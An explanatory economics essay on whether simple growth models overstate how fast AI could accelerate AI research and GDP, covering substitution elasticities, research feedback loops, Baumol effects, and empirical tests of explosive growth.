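# Do simple growth models overstate how fast AI accelerates research and the economy?

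## What the models predict and how a simplification can bias them

Growth economics is the study of why economies produce more from one decade to the next. Its main tool is the growth model, a short set of equations that links output to workers, machines and ideas. Economists have used such models to work out what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) took over most work, or most of the research that improves AI itself. Their answers range from growth that barely changes to growth that speeds up without limit within years or decades. Critics of the models that predict rapid acceleration say they do so because they are simple. Judging that criticism requires a few ideas from growth economics and attention to which kind of speed a model predicts.

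### Growth, production and substitution

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large differences in income over time. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts from the fact that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply income per person almost twentyfold. Total world output grows somewhat faster. In July, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to the Australian Industry Group (2026), a business association.

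Economists usually define explosive growth as world output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, and is nearly fourteen times as large after a decade. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also require output to exceed 130% of its previous peak, so that a rebound from a crash does not count.

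A production function is a formula for how much an economy makes from given inputs. A common one is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and α, typically about a third, sets how much output depends on capital. The multiplier A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Nobody observes TFP directly, so economists infer it from the growth in output that capital and labour don't explain. If capital and labour both grow by 1% and output grows by 3%, TFP accounts for the other 2 percentage points.

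The harm from a shortage of one input depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. In an economy with two equally important inputs, machine work M and human work H, both start at 1, then M grows while H stays at 1. If σ = 1, output is the square root of M × H. If σ = 0.5, output is 2 ÷ (1/M + 1/H).

| Machine work (human work stays at 1) | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
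|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 100 | just under 2 |

With σ = 1, output has no ceiling, but raising it tenfold takes a hundredfold increase in machine work. With σ = 0.5, output has a ceiling of 2, which only more human work can raise. Human work is then a bottleneck, an input that limits output however much the others grow.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour in the US economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a σ below 1 to the many tasks that make up production, which they call weak links. The two values can differ because firms can move a task from people to machines, which makes capital a better substitute for labour than one task is for another.

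The predicted gain depends heavily on the exact value of σ. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports a calculation by Jones where AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The two-input economy above gives the same 19% if machine work is unlimited and σ is about 0.2. At σ = 0.5 the gain would be 100%, and at σ = 1 it would have no limit.

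### Four things that can accelerate

People use "AI acceleration" for at least four quantities, and a model can be right about one of them and badly wrong about another.

One prediction concerns the pace of AI research, meaning how much AI systems improve in a year. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that once AI does all of this research, the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that the returns to research stay at their estimated historical level and that no other bottleneck appears. It does not cover GDP.

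The share of tasks that AI could do differs from the share it actually does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research as automatable when AI can match human researchers at equal cost, but adds that people may still do that research because adoption is slow or regulation forbids the change. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes a measure called observed exposure, which counts only tasks where people already use AI at work in an automated way. According to Fortune (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who devised the measure, found that in most sectors actual use is a fraction of what the tools could feasibly do.

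Even the share of work AI does depends on what one counts. Chan and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and it completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Neither figure measures how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% were a share of working hours and AI did that part instantly, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would finish only 1.35 times as fast.

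Explosive growth is defined by measured output, usually GDP, which is the quantity furthest removed from laboratory research. Jones points out that a person with a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. Cunningham and colleagues model this gap by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. If narrow capabilities feed back into research and broad ones lag, AI research can accelerate without the economy doing so.

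### Whether growth explodes, and when

In some models, output or technology reaches infinity at a finite date, called a mathematical singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats the singularity as a sign that something missing from the equations must take over before that date, but notes that the model may still describe the earlier years well.

Whether a model predicts explosive growth is a separate question from when it predicts that growth will come. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, argue that if machines that do all work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Their argument supports rapid growth at some point, but it would be equally sound if that growth came in 2040 or in 2240. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical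 pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, the same model has income becoming infinite around 2060, so even this explosion takes more than thirty years to arrive.

Whether growth counts as explosive can even depend on timing. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, σ is 0.5, and all existing inputs move into the remaining 10% of tasks. Output ends up 100 times higher. Economists call a one-off rise like this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which lasts. A hundredfold rise means growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, 30% if it takes about seventeen and a half, and less than 10% if it takes fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive rates are likely in this case unless the change takes much longer than a decade, but they concede that long delays are possible.

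### Which way an omission pushes

Critics say that models predicting rapid acceleration leave out whatever is slow. *Making AI Inevitable (2025)* argues that a sector with little innovation holds back every sector that depends on it, and that forecasts of an AI transformation tend to overlook this. Jones's argument about weak links is a version of the same criticism.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve AI in particular. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers investment can increase, and its inventors don't tend to concentrate on the tasks that slow everything else down. All three omissions would make a model understate how fast AI accelerates growth, so the direction of a simple model's bias depends on what it leaves out.

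A model that leaves out a needed complementary input overstates growth. Suppose a model assumes that output is proportional to machine work, which grows by 30% a year. Its output then rises nearly fourteenfold in ten years. But if production also needs human work, which stays fixed, and σ = 0.5 as in the table, output grows by 13% in the first year and 2% in the tenth, and less than doubles over the ten years. The error is small at first and grows with time. It would be smaller if σ were closer to 1, or if the missing input were growing too.

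Leaving a fixed input such as land out of a model can change whether it predicts indefinite acceleration, even if growth is very fast either way. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can replace labour but land is fixed, with σ = 1 between land and everything else. Without land in the model, growth accelerates indefinitely as long as technology improves. If land receives 5% of income, growth settles at 20 times the rate of TFP growth. TFP growth of 1% a year then gives output growth of 20%, compared with 1.5% at capital's present share of income, about a third.

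A model predicts growth that is too slow if it leaves out a feedback loop, in which having more of something speeds up its production. Cunningham and colleagues add up the loops through which better algorithms speed up the discovery of still better ones. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by 0.4% directly, because new ideas build on old ones. This is less than 1%, so with a fixed research staff, percentage growth in algorithms slows over time. But if better algorithms also make AI a better researcher, and this raises the rate of discovery by another 0.7%, the total is 1.1% and growth speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues' own numerical estimate errs towards caution by leaving out the loop in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips. They leave it out partly because they expect it to be slower.

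A model that leaves out the feedback loop from progress to research speed can predict dates that are too late. If each year's worth of progress at today's pace makes research 20% faster, the first year's worth takes a year, the second takes ten months, and the third takes just over eight. Ten years' worth takes about five years, so a model without the loop predicts it five years too late. The steps shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into six years, so progress reaches a singularity at year six.

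The same sum also leaves out any lower limit on how long each step takes. Ord calls the time needed to complete the loop once the generation time, and shows that no singularity can occur unless it falls rapidly towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that training a new AI system can currently take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing system without training a new one. If each step takes at least three months, the singularity disappears. Ten years' worth of progress still arrives only about four weeks later, but fifty years' worth takes fifteen years instead of six.

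Even when a model leaves nothing out, its singularity can be partly an artefact of the equation chosen. Many models make the speed of progress proportional to the level of technology raised to some power, and if that power is above 1, technology becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that other plausible equations, such as one that makes the speed proportional to the level times its logarithm, give growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

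Past bottlenecks need different treatment, because a parameter fitted to past data already partly reflects them. Modellers often estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose effort and technology have both doubled every year, so that r is 1, but technology would have quadrupled every year if researchers had never had to queue for computers. Without the queues, r would have been 2, so the estimate of 1 already accounts for them. A critic who halves r to allow for queues counts them twice, and the adjusted model then predicts progress that is too slow.

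However, the estimate describes only the conditions in which the data arose. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 from a few years when algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments each roughly tripled annually. If AI instead supplied a hundred times as many researchers to share the same number of computers, they would wait longer for computers than researchers did at any point in the data, and an r of 1 would be too high. Coey argues that AI could also make past results easier to find and recombine, in which case an r fitted to the years before that change would be too low.

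### Two tests

Researchers can test how much a simplification matters by adding the missing feature to the model and seeing how far the predicted date moves. The result depends on the milestone. In the calculation above, the three-month floor barely changed when ten years' worth of progress arrived, but it removed the singularity, so both critics and defenders of the simplification could cite that calculation. The result also depends on the strength given to the new feature, which is often a guess, and on the rest of the model staying the same.

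The other test, comparing forecasts with events, avoids the modeller's guesses but has its own difficulties. The forecast and the event have to concern the same quantity. A jump in the share of code that AI writes, for example, doesn't test a forecast of GDP. Output can also rise because firms are building AI, before anyone has become more productive by using it. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), for example, attributes higher growth in countries in the technology supply chain to AI-driven demand. Finally, a model that predicts a growth explosion in 2060 may predict about the same growth for 2026 as a model that predicts no explosion, so several years of ordinary growth would count heavily against forecasts of an early explosion but only slightly against forecasts of a late one.

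## How the simplest models produce explosive growth

Many models that predict explosive growth contain an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why growth had been so steady. The number of researchers had risen enormously over the twentieth century, yet technology had not advanced any faster. In Trammell and Korinek's notation, the equation is:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ ÷ A^β

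Here A is technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, so that doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

If λ is 1 and β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a fixed research workforce can achieve to an eighth. To keep growth steady, the workforce must expand eightfold with each doubling. For any values of λ and β, growth is steady when L^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, so technology grows at λ/β times the rate of the research workforce. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the US economy, based on estimates that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. At that value, the research workforce has to grow by about 3% a year for technology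 to grow by 1%.

A country can raise the share of its people who do research only up to a point, so in the long run research can grow only as fast as the population. This limits how fast technology can grow. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century. The United Nations projects that population growth will slow, so Davidson expects growth in income per person to slow too unless advanced AI is developed.

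### Workers built from output

The same equation can produce explosive growth if higher output leads to more workers. Davidson argues that it did for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop, and growth stopped accelerating.

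Some of the evidence for this account comes from Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had lost contact with each other some 10,000 years ago. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in exactly the same order as their original populations. However, five regions is a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate. The data on output before 1500 are also too poor to rule out that growth was roughly constant until about 1600 and then rose in a single slow step. Davidson thinks the loop is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it.

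If AI could do people's work, firms could again turn output into workers, this time by buying chips and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu express output as Y = A × K^d, where K is everything that investment can build, including AI workers. The exponent d is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. It equals 1 if duplicating every factory and its workers would double output. The copies would need no new ideas, because any number of factories can use the same design.

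Suppose investment raises both research effort and K by 1%. Technology eventually rises by r%, or 0.32%. If d is 1, the extra machines and AI workers add another 1%, so output rises by 1.32%. Because output has grown by more than the inputs, it can fund a larger percentage increase in them in the next round, and growth accelerates. This happens whenever r + d is above 1. If the sum is below 1, each round's increase is smaller than the last, and growth fades unless something else sustains it.

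With r at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as d is above 0.68. Land is therefore a weaker obstacle here than in Trammell and Korinek's case where technology improves at a fixed rate. With the same 5% share for land, d is 0.95, so growth still accelerates indefinitely. If σ between land and everything else is below 1, natural resources eventually slow growth, but Trammell and Korinek expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period first.

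Automating research alone has a weaker effect. If production still needs people, d stays near capital's present share of a third, and r + d is only about 0.65. In Trammell and Korinek's version, which has σ below 1 in production, automated research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate. Growth could still be rapid for a while. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

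The value of r is uncertain. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of 0.6, which corrects for the fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grow. AI developers could avoid that fall by copying their best system. Even 0.6 is not quite enough for explosive growth if d is a third. Trammell and Korinek also cite data that imply an r of about 5 for semiconductors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows for such differences by modelling several research sectors. Where AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, as in Ord's version of the equation, growth explodes only if r is above 1.

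### Capital that replaces labour

Growth can also become explosive without any new ideas. In today's economy, extra machines add less and less if the number of workers stays the same. Davidson's example is a world that keeps producing laptops until there is nobody left to use the extra ones. If machines can do the work of their users, returns stop falling and output (Y) becomes proportional to capital (K), so Y = A × K. In the simplest case, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output, capital and output both grow at a rate of s × A, minus the rate at which machines wear out.

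Whether this growth is explosive depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, this puts the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. If the economy invests 20% of its output, their formula gives growth of almost exactly 30% a year. They do not strongly endorse the calculation, which leaves out the cost of robot bodies and any rise in chip prices as demand grows.

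The result also depends heavily on the inputs. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is within the range of estimates they cite, growth falls to about 6%. But hardware prices had been halving every two and a half years, and a decade of that trend would raise the 6% to about 42%. The calculation also ignores depreciation. If machines and chips lost 30% of their value each year, investing 20% of output would produce no growth at all. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that investing 40% would restore 30% growth, and that some East Asian economies have saved that much.

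If technology also improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises by the same percentage each year. With technology improving by 1% a year, a growth rate of 30% would take about 70 years to reach 60%. Output grows explosively throughout but never becomes infinite.

This can work even if machines replace people in only some kinds of production. In another of Trammell and Korinek's cases, machines can build more machines unaided, but making consumer goods still requires human labour, and σ equals 1. If capital's share in making those goods is a third, a machine stock growing by 30% a year raises consumption by 10% a year. With σ below 1, the need for human labour would hold consumption back much more.

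### Objections and odds

Models of this kind predate the current debate. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%. Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review were the first to set out the case for explosive growth in full, along with the objections to it.

Davidson assumes AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use. One objection is that no country has come near 30% growth. Davidson finds this unconvincing, because the same reasoning would have led people in 1750 to rule out growth of 3%. A more persuasive objection is that no sector of the economy was growing explosively. William Nordhaus ran seven tests for early signs of such growth in US data up to 2014. Five found none, and the other two implied a date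 around 2100. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was unlikely before about 2040, but that the tests provided little evidence about the second half of the century.

Davidson also accepts that some tasks might still need people, and that regulation, physical experiments or the supply of materials might slow growth. Davidson puts the probability that such bottlenecks prevent 30% growth at less than half, but reports spending very little time on this question.

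Davidson puts the probability that suitable AI arrives by 2100 at over 30%, and the probability that explosive growth then follows at over a third, so the probability of both is over 10%. The guide to the report's appendices gives about 30% for explosive growth by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu cite that figure as conditional on the AI arriving, but the guide does not include that condition. Both estimates for explosive growth are far higher than economists expected. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, all the experts thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, though the survey had given them no information about advanced AI.

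Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can do most or all of the work people do. They give each of nine objections a range for the probability that it blocks explosive growth.

| Objection | Probability that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | Restrictions would have to last for decades across the world, despite huge gains from evading them |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land more than sixtyfold |
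| Automation spreads slowly | 10–33% | The transition is unlikely to take more than 30 to 40 years |
| AI is too hard to control or trust | 10–33% | People would have to keep about a quarter of tasks, with σ near 1/3 |
| GDP statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past revisions of GDP show little systematic error |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Cheap AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
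| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% | Output still rises eightfold if this covers a quarter of tasks and σ is 1/3 |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them let investment produce labour |
| Physical laws limit growth | 1–10% | The economy is still far from those limits |

The reply about slow automation leaves little room for a longer transition. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a ten-thousandfold rise in output, which would mean average growth of only 12% a year if it took 80 years. If it took 40 years, the slow end of what they think plausible, growth would average 26% a year, which is still not explosive. However, they expect automating the last tasks to raise output the most, so growth near the end of the transition could be much faster than the average.

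If the nine objections were independent, multiplying the chances that each one fails to prevent explosive growth would put the probability of such growth between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are linked. Several require a low σ, for example, and intelligence, if very powerful, would help overcome many obstacles at once. They conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, meaning 33% to 66% on their scale. They call anything below 20% unreasonably low. All these figures are their own judgements, and the final range depends heavily on how closely they think the objections are linked.

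### Knife edges and infinite output

Economists have long criticised growth models that work only if a parameter has one exact value, a requirement known as a knife-edge condition. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, for example, growth stays at a constant rate only if r + d is exactly 1. Nobody has a good reason to expect that value, and any deviation from it makes growth either speed up without limit or fade.

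Davidson replies that the criticism applies to steady growth. Acceleration only requires a sum above 1, which covers a wide range of values. Jones's equation avoids the problem by relying on population growth, but steady growth then requires the population to grow at a constant rate, which demographers do not expect. A 2020 model by Pietro Peretto produces steady growth without a knife-edge condition, because new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly. Davidson finds this model implausible because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, but he still gives slightly more weight to steady growth because of it.

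The reply does not show that d will be as high as 0.68. A value that high requires machines to replace human labour across most of the economy. If σ is below 1 and people must still do even one essential task, that task eventually limits the acceleration. Davidson accepts this, but argues that growth could be explosive for a time before the remaining human work takes up a large share of spending.

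A related complaint is that many of these models predict infinite output in a finite time. The economist Robert Solow thought it was one thing to say that a quantity will eventually pass any limit, and quite another to say that "it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Davidson replies, much as Ord does, that such a model can still be accurate before it breaks down. Some models also predict explosive growth without a singularity, such as the one in which capital replaces labour and technology improves at a steady rate.

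Jones's equation could also be wrong about what limits technology. In a 2026 survey in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek describe two rival theories. In one, experiments have to be done in sequence, so extra researchers eventually add nothing. In the other, faster innovation gives each inventor less time to profit, which discourages investment in research. If either is right, automating research may not speed up growth much. But growth would still accelerate if machines replaced people in production, because this acceleration needs only steady technological progress.

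### How soon growth becomes explosive

Even if growth is certain to accelerate, it may take a long time to become explosive. Suppose that output grows according to dY/dt = k × Y^Φ, where k is a constant and Φ is the strength of feedback. If Φ is 1, the percentage growth rate g stays the same. If Φ is above 1, each 1% rise in output raises g by (Φ − 1)%. It follows that 1/g falls by Φ − 1 every year. When 1/g reaches zero, growth is infinite, so the time to the singularity is:

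t = 1/((Φ − 1)g)

With initial growth of 4.2% a year, 1/g starts at 23.8. If Φ is 2.06, 1/g falls by 1.06 a year and reaches zero after about 22.5 years. The table also gives the time until growth reaches 30%, assuming continuous growth.

| Φ | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until singularity | Years until singularity if Φ is 0.1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.06 | 19 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 41 | 48 | 60 |
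| 1.1 | 205 | 238 | never |

An error of 0.1 in Φ moves the date of the singularity by less than three years when feedback is strong. Near the threshold of 1, the same error can halve the wait or remove the singularity, because the formula divides by the small gap between Φ and 1. Errors in initial growth matter less. Starting from 3% instead of 4.2% makes the wait 40% longer, whatever the value of Φ.

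In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, if λ is 1 and technology and capital are accelerating together, Φ equals 2 − 1/(r + d), which is always below 2. With r at 0.32 and d at 1, Φ is about 1.24. Starting from growth of 4.2%, the singularity is about 98 years away. If cheap AI workers first raised growth to 30%, it would be about 14 years away. How soon it arrives therefore depends mostly on the initial jump in growth, which depends on uncertain estimates of what an AI worker costs.

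The wait is far longer if d is barely high enough for a singularity. At a d of 0.7, Φ is about 1.02, and the singularity is about 1,200 years away if growth starts at 4.2%. With the same d, if r were 0.29 instead of 0.32, r + d would be below 1 and the singularity would never come.

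## Baumol effects: work and sectors that AI does not improve

Models that predict explosive growth usually need machines to replace people across most of the economy. If some work keeps improving slowly, it can limit how fast the whole economy grows. The economist William Baumol made this argument in 1967, as *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) recounts. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while spending shifts toward sectors where productivity grows slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease.

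### A fast sector and a slow one

Suppose an economy has two sectors, information and handicrafts, and labour is the only input. Productivity grows by 10% a year in information and by 1% in handicrafts. People at first spend half their income on each, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. Information becomes about 8% cheaper each year relative to handicrafts. Because σ is below 1, people buy more information, but not enough to offset its lower price, so its share of spending falls. Overall growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending.

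| Year | Share of spending on information | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 40 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 60 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Overall growth falls by four fifths even though neither sector slows down. After a century, the information sector employs 1.4% of workers, down from half, but produces about 380 times as much as it did at the start. Handicrafts employ nearly everyone else and produce about five times as much as they did at the start.

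If σ were 1, spending would stay evenly split and growth would stay at 5.5%. If σ were 2, information would take 85% of spending after 20 years, and overall growth would approach 10%. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) calls this reverse case "growth euphoria". Even then, overall growth cannot exceed the faster sector's growth, so a shift in what consumers buy cannot cause a singularity by itself.

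Nordhaus looked for the effect in 89 categories of US consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. Spending tended to shift slightly away from the categories whose prices fell fastest, as it would if σ were below 1. These shifts lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology as a group was an exception, gaining share as its prices fell. The Baumol effect has been a weak drag on growth so far, though it would strengthen if AI widened the productivity gap between sectors.

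### From sectors to tasks

Aghion and colleagues apply Baumol's argument to the tasks that make up production, with σ below 1 between them. Machines do a share b of the tasks and people do the rest. If K is capital and L is labour, the income of capital relative to that of labour is:

capital's share ÷ labour's share = (b/(1−b))^(1/σ) ÷ (K/L)^((1−σ)/σ)

Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while adding machines without automating more tasks lowers it, because the price of the work machines do falls faster than its quantity grows. For example, if σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks and there are two units of capital per worker, capital receives a third of income. If capital per worker then doubles, capital's share falls to a fifth. Raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to about 59% would bring it back to a third. Aghion and colleagues use these offsetting effects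 to reconcile two centuries of automation with a capital share that was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

Long-run growth depends on how far automation goes. If machines take over every task by some date, output becomes proportional to capital, and growth accelerates for as long as technology improves. If machines also take over all research, output can become infinite by a finite date. In the version where people still make the goods, this requires r to be above 1.

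If machines never take over some tasks, those tasks eventually limit output, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, where output rises a hundredfold once. Once they do, growth is only as fast as technological progress in the remaining human tasks. Similarly, automating a fixed share of research tasks speeds up discovery for a while, but in a semi-endogenous model it does not change the long-run growth rate.

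The human share of tasks can also shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Suppose machines take over a fixed percentage x of the remaining human tasks each year. The same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a workforce growing by x/(1−σ) a year. With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of about 2% a year, even with no other technological progress. After 300 years, people would do only 5% of the tasks. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation of such an economy, labour still receives about two thirds of income, because the remaining human tasks are so scarce. But if automation is fast enough relative to investment, labour's share falls to zero and growth depends on capital alone.

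Gradual automation of research can raise growth permanently in the same way. If σ between research tasks is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the tasks still done by people each year, effective research effort grows by 2% a year even if the number of researchers stays constant. With r at 0.32, the estimate for the whole US economy, this raises annual technology growth by about 0.6 percentage points.

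All these results depend on σ being below 1. Aghion and colleagues show that if σ equals 1, a singularity can occur once machines do a large enough share of tasks, even though people still do the rest.

Replacing people is also not enough if the machines that replace them improve slowly. Aghion and colleagues note that computing speed rose by a factor of about 100 billion between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants became only modestly more efficient and face limits set by thermodynamics. Even an AI far more intelligent than people might be unable to change those limits, but it could still raise output by building more power plants. Growth could therefore accelerate if machines could do all the remaining tasks cheaply and kept improving at least somewhat.

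### The most that a group of tasks can add

A simpler calculation gives the largest possible gain from AI if everything else in the economy stays the same. Suppose AI improves tasks that account for a share s of all costs. Let M be the amount of this work that gets done and H the amount of all other work, with both starting at 1. Output is then:

Y = [s × M^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1−s) × H^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

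If σ is below 1, the exponent on M is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as M grows without limit. H remains at 1, which leaves:

Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) derives the same formula for the stages of software production. The table applies the formula to the whole economy, assuming that software accounts for 2% of costs and all cognitive work for a third.

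| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

The 19% matches Jones's figure for cognitive labour, which is based on a larger share (a half) and a lower σ. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 makes the gain from cognitive work more than twelve times as large, a much bigger effect than changing the share from a third to a half.

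The value of σ also determines how capable AI has to be to deliver most of the gain. If σ is low, most of the gain comes early, and further improvements in AI add little. With σ at 0.3, doubling the amount of cognitive work raises output by 14%, out of a possible 19%. With σ at 0.75, doubling it raises output by 24% and a tenfold increase raises it by 80%, out of a possible 238%.

### Estimates of σ

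Economists usually estimate σ from how spending responds to prices. If the cost of renting machines halves relative to wages and σ is 0.5, spending on machines falls by about 29% relative to spending on labour. If σ is 1.5, it rises by about 41%.

Most such studies measure σ between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that finds an average of 0.3. Two more recent papers estimate 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also replace labour by moving whole tasks to machines. They use 0.3 in their own model, but as upper limits these estimates would allow a σ between tasks anywhere from near zero to about 0.7.

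Nordhaus, by contrast, concludes from a review of the evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is close to 1, and that the data cannot reliably show whether it is above or below. For information capital (computers, software and similar assets), the elasticity appears to be above 1, though it may be lower for equipment since 2000.

Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. A σ below 1 would produce this pattern. By contrast, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, find that the share of income going to software, including research to develop it, has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the rise occurred in the industries that produce software, so it is weaker evidence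 about whether other firms are replacing workers with software.

Bontadini and colleagues also explain why σ between tasks is hard to estimate. In their example, a firm that makes dance videos needs both dancing and computer code. The firm can replace programmers with software within the coding task, but it may not be able to make up for less dancing with more code. Data on the firm's total spending combine both kinds of substitution, while σ between tasks, which sets the limit on output, measures only the second.

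Errors in measuring prices can also distort the estimates. Bontadini and colleagues calculate that the price of using leading AI models fell by about 25% a year between 2023 and 2026, or about 39% after adjusting for the models' growing capability. If wages were constant, an economist who estimated σ at 0.3 using the 25% figure would get about 0.6 using the 39% figure. Firms also need time to reorganise before they can make full use of AI, so estimates from early data may understate how much firms will eventually substitute AI for labour.

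Finally, past estimates are based on machines that could take over only certain kinds of work. AI might take over many more without changing σ between tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which σ is below 1, but accumulating data keeps making machines more productive until capital can effectively replace labour. Output then becomes infinite in finite time. A low σ therefore limits growth only while people keep some essential tasks.

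### Nordhaus's tests

Besides the test of consumer spending, Nordhaus ran six tests for signs that production was approaching explosive growth, which the paper defines as growth above 20% a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of them with data up to mid-2026.

| Sign of approaching explosive growth | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
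|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear | Dropped because timely estimates are hard to obtain |
| Faster productivity growth | No | Neutral |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but a century or so away | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped because the ratio could eventually fall |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes, but over a century away | Strong for software and research, mild for computing equipment |
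| Unmeasured gains appearing as productivity growth outside information technology | No | Dropped because regular data are lacking |

Nordhaus extended past trends to estimate dates for the two positive results. In a simulation with σ at 1.25, growth passed 20% a year when capital received about 80% of income. Capital's share of US income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100.

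The Stanford researchers added other measures, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. Two provide strong evidence of a transformation, four provide mild evidence and six are neutral. The neutral measures include growth in output, labour productivity and TFP. Overall, the researchers see no decisive evidence.

The two strong results may have little to do with AI. The researchers compare recent data with a range centred on each measure's 2010 trend level, so a measure that was already rising can leave the range just by continuing to rise. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock have both been rising since before the current AI boom.

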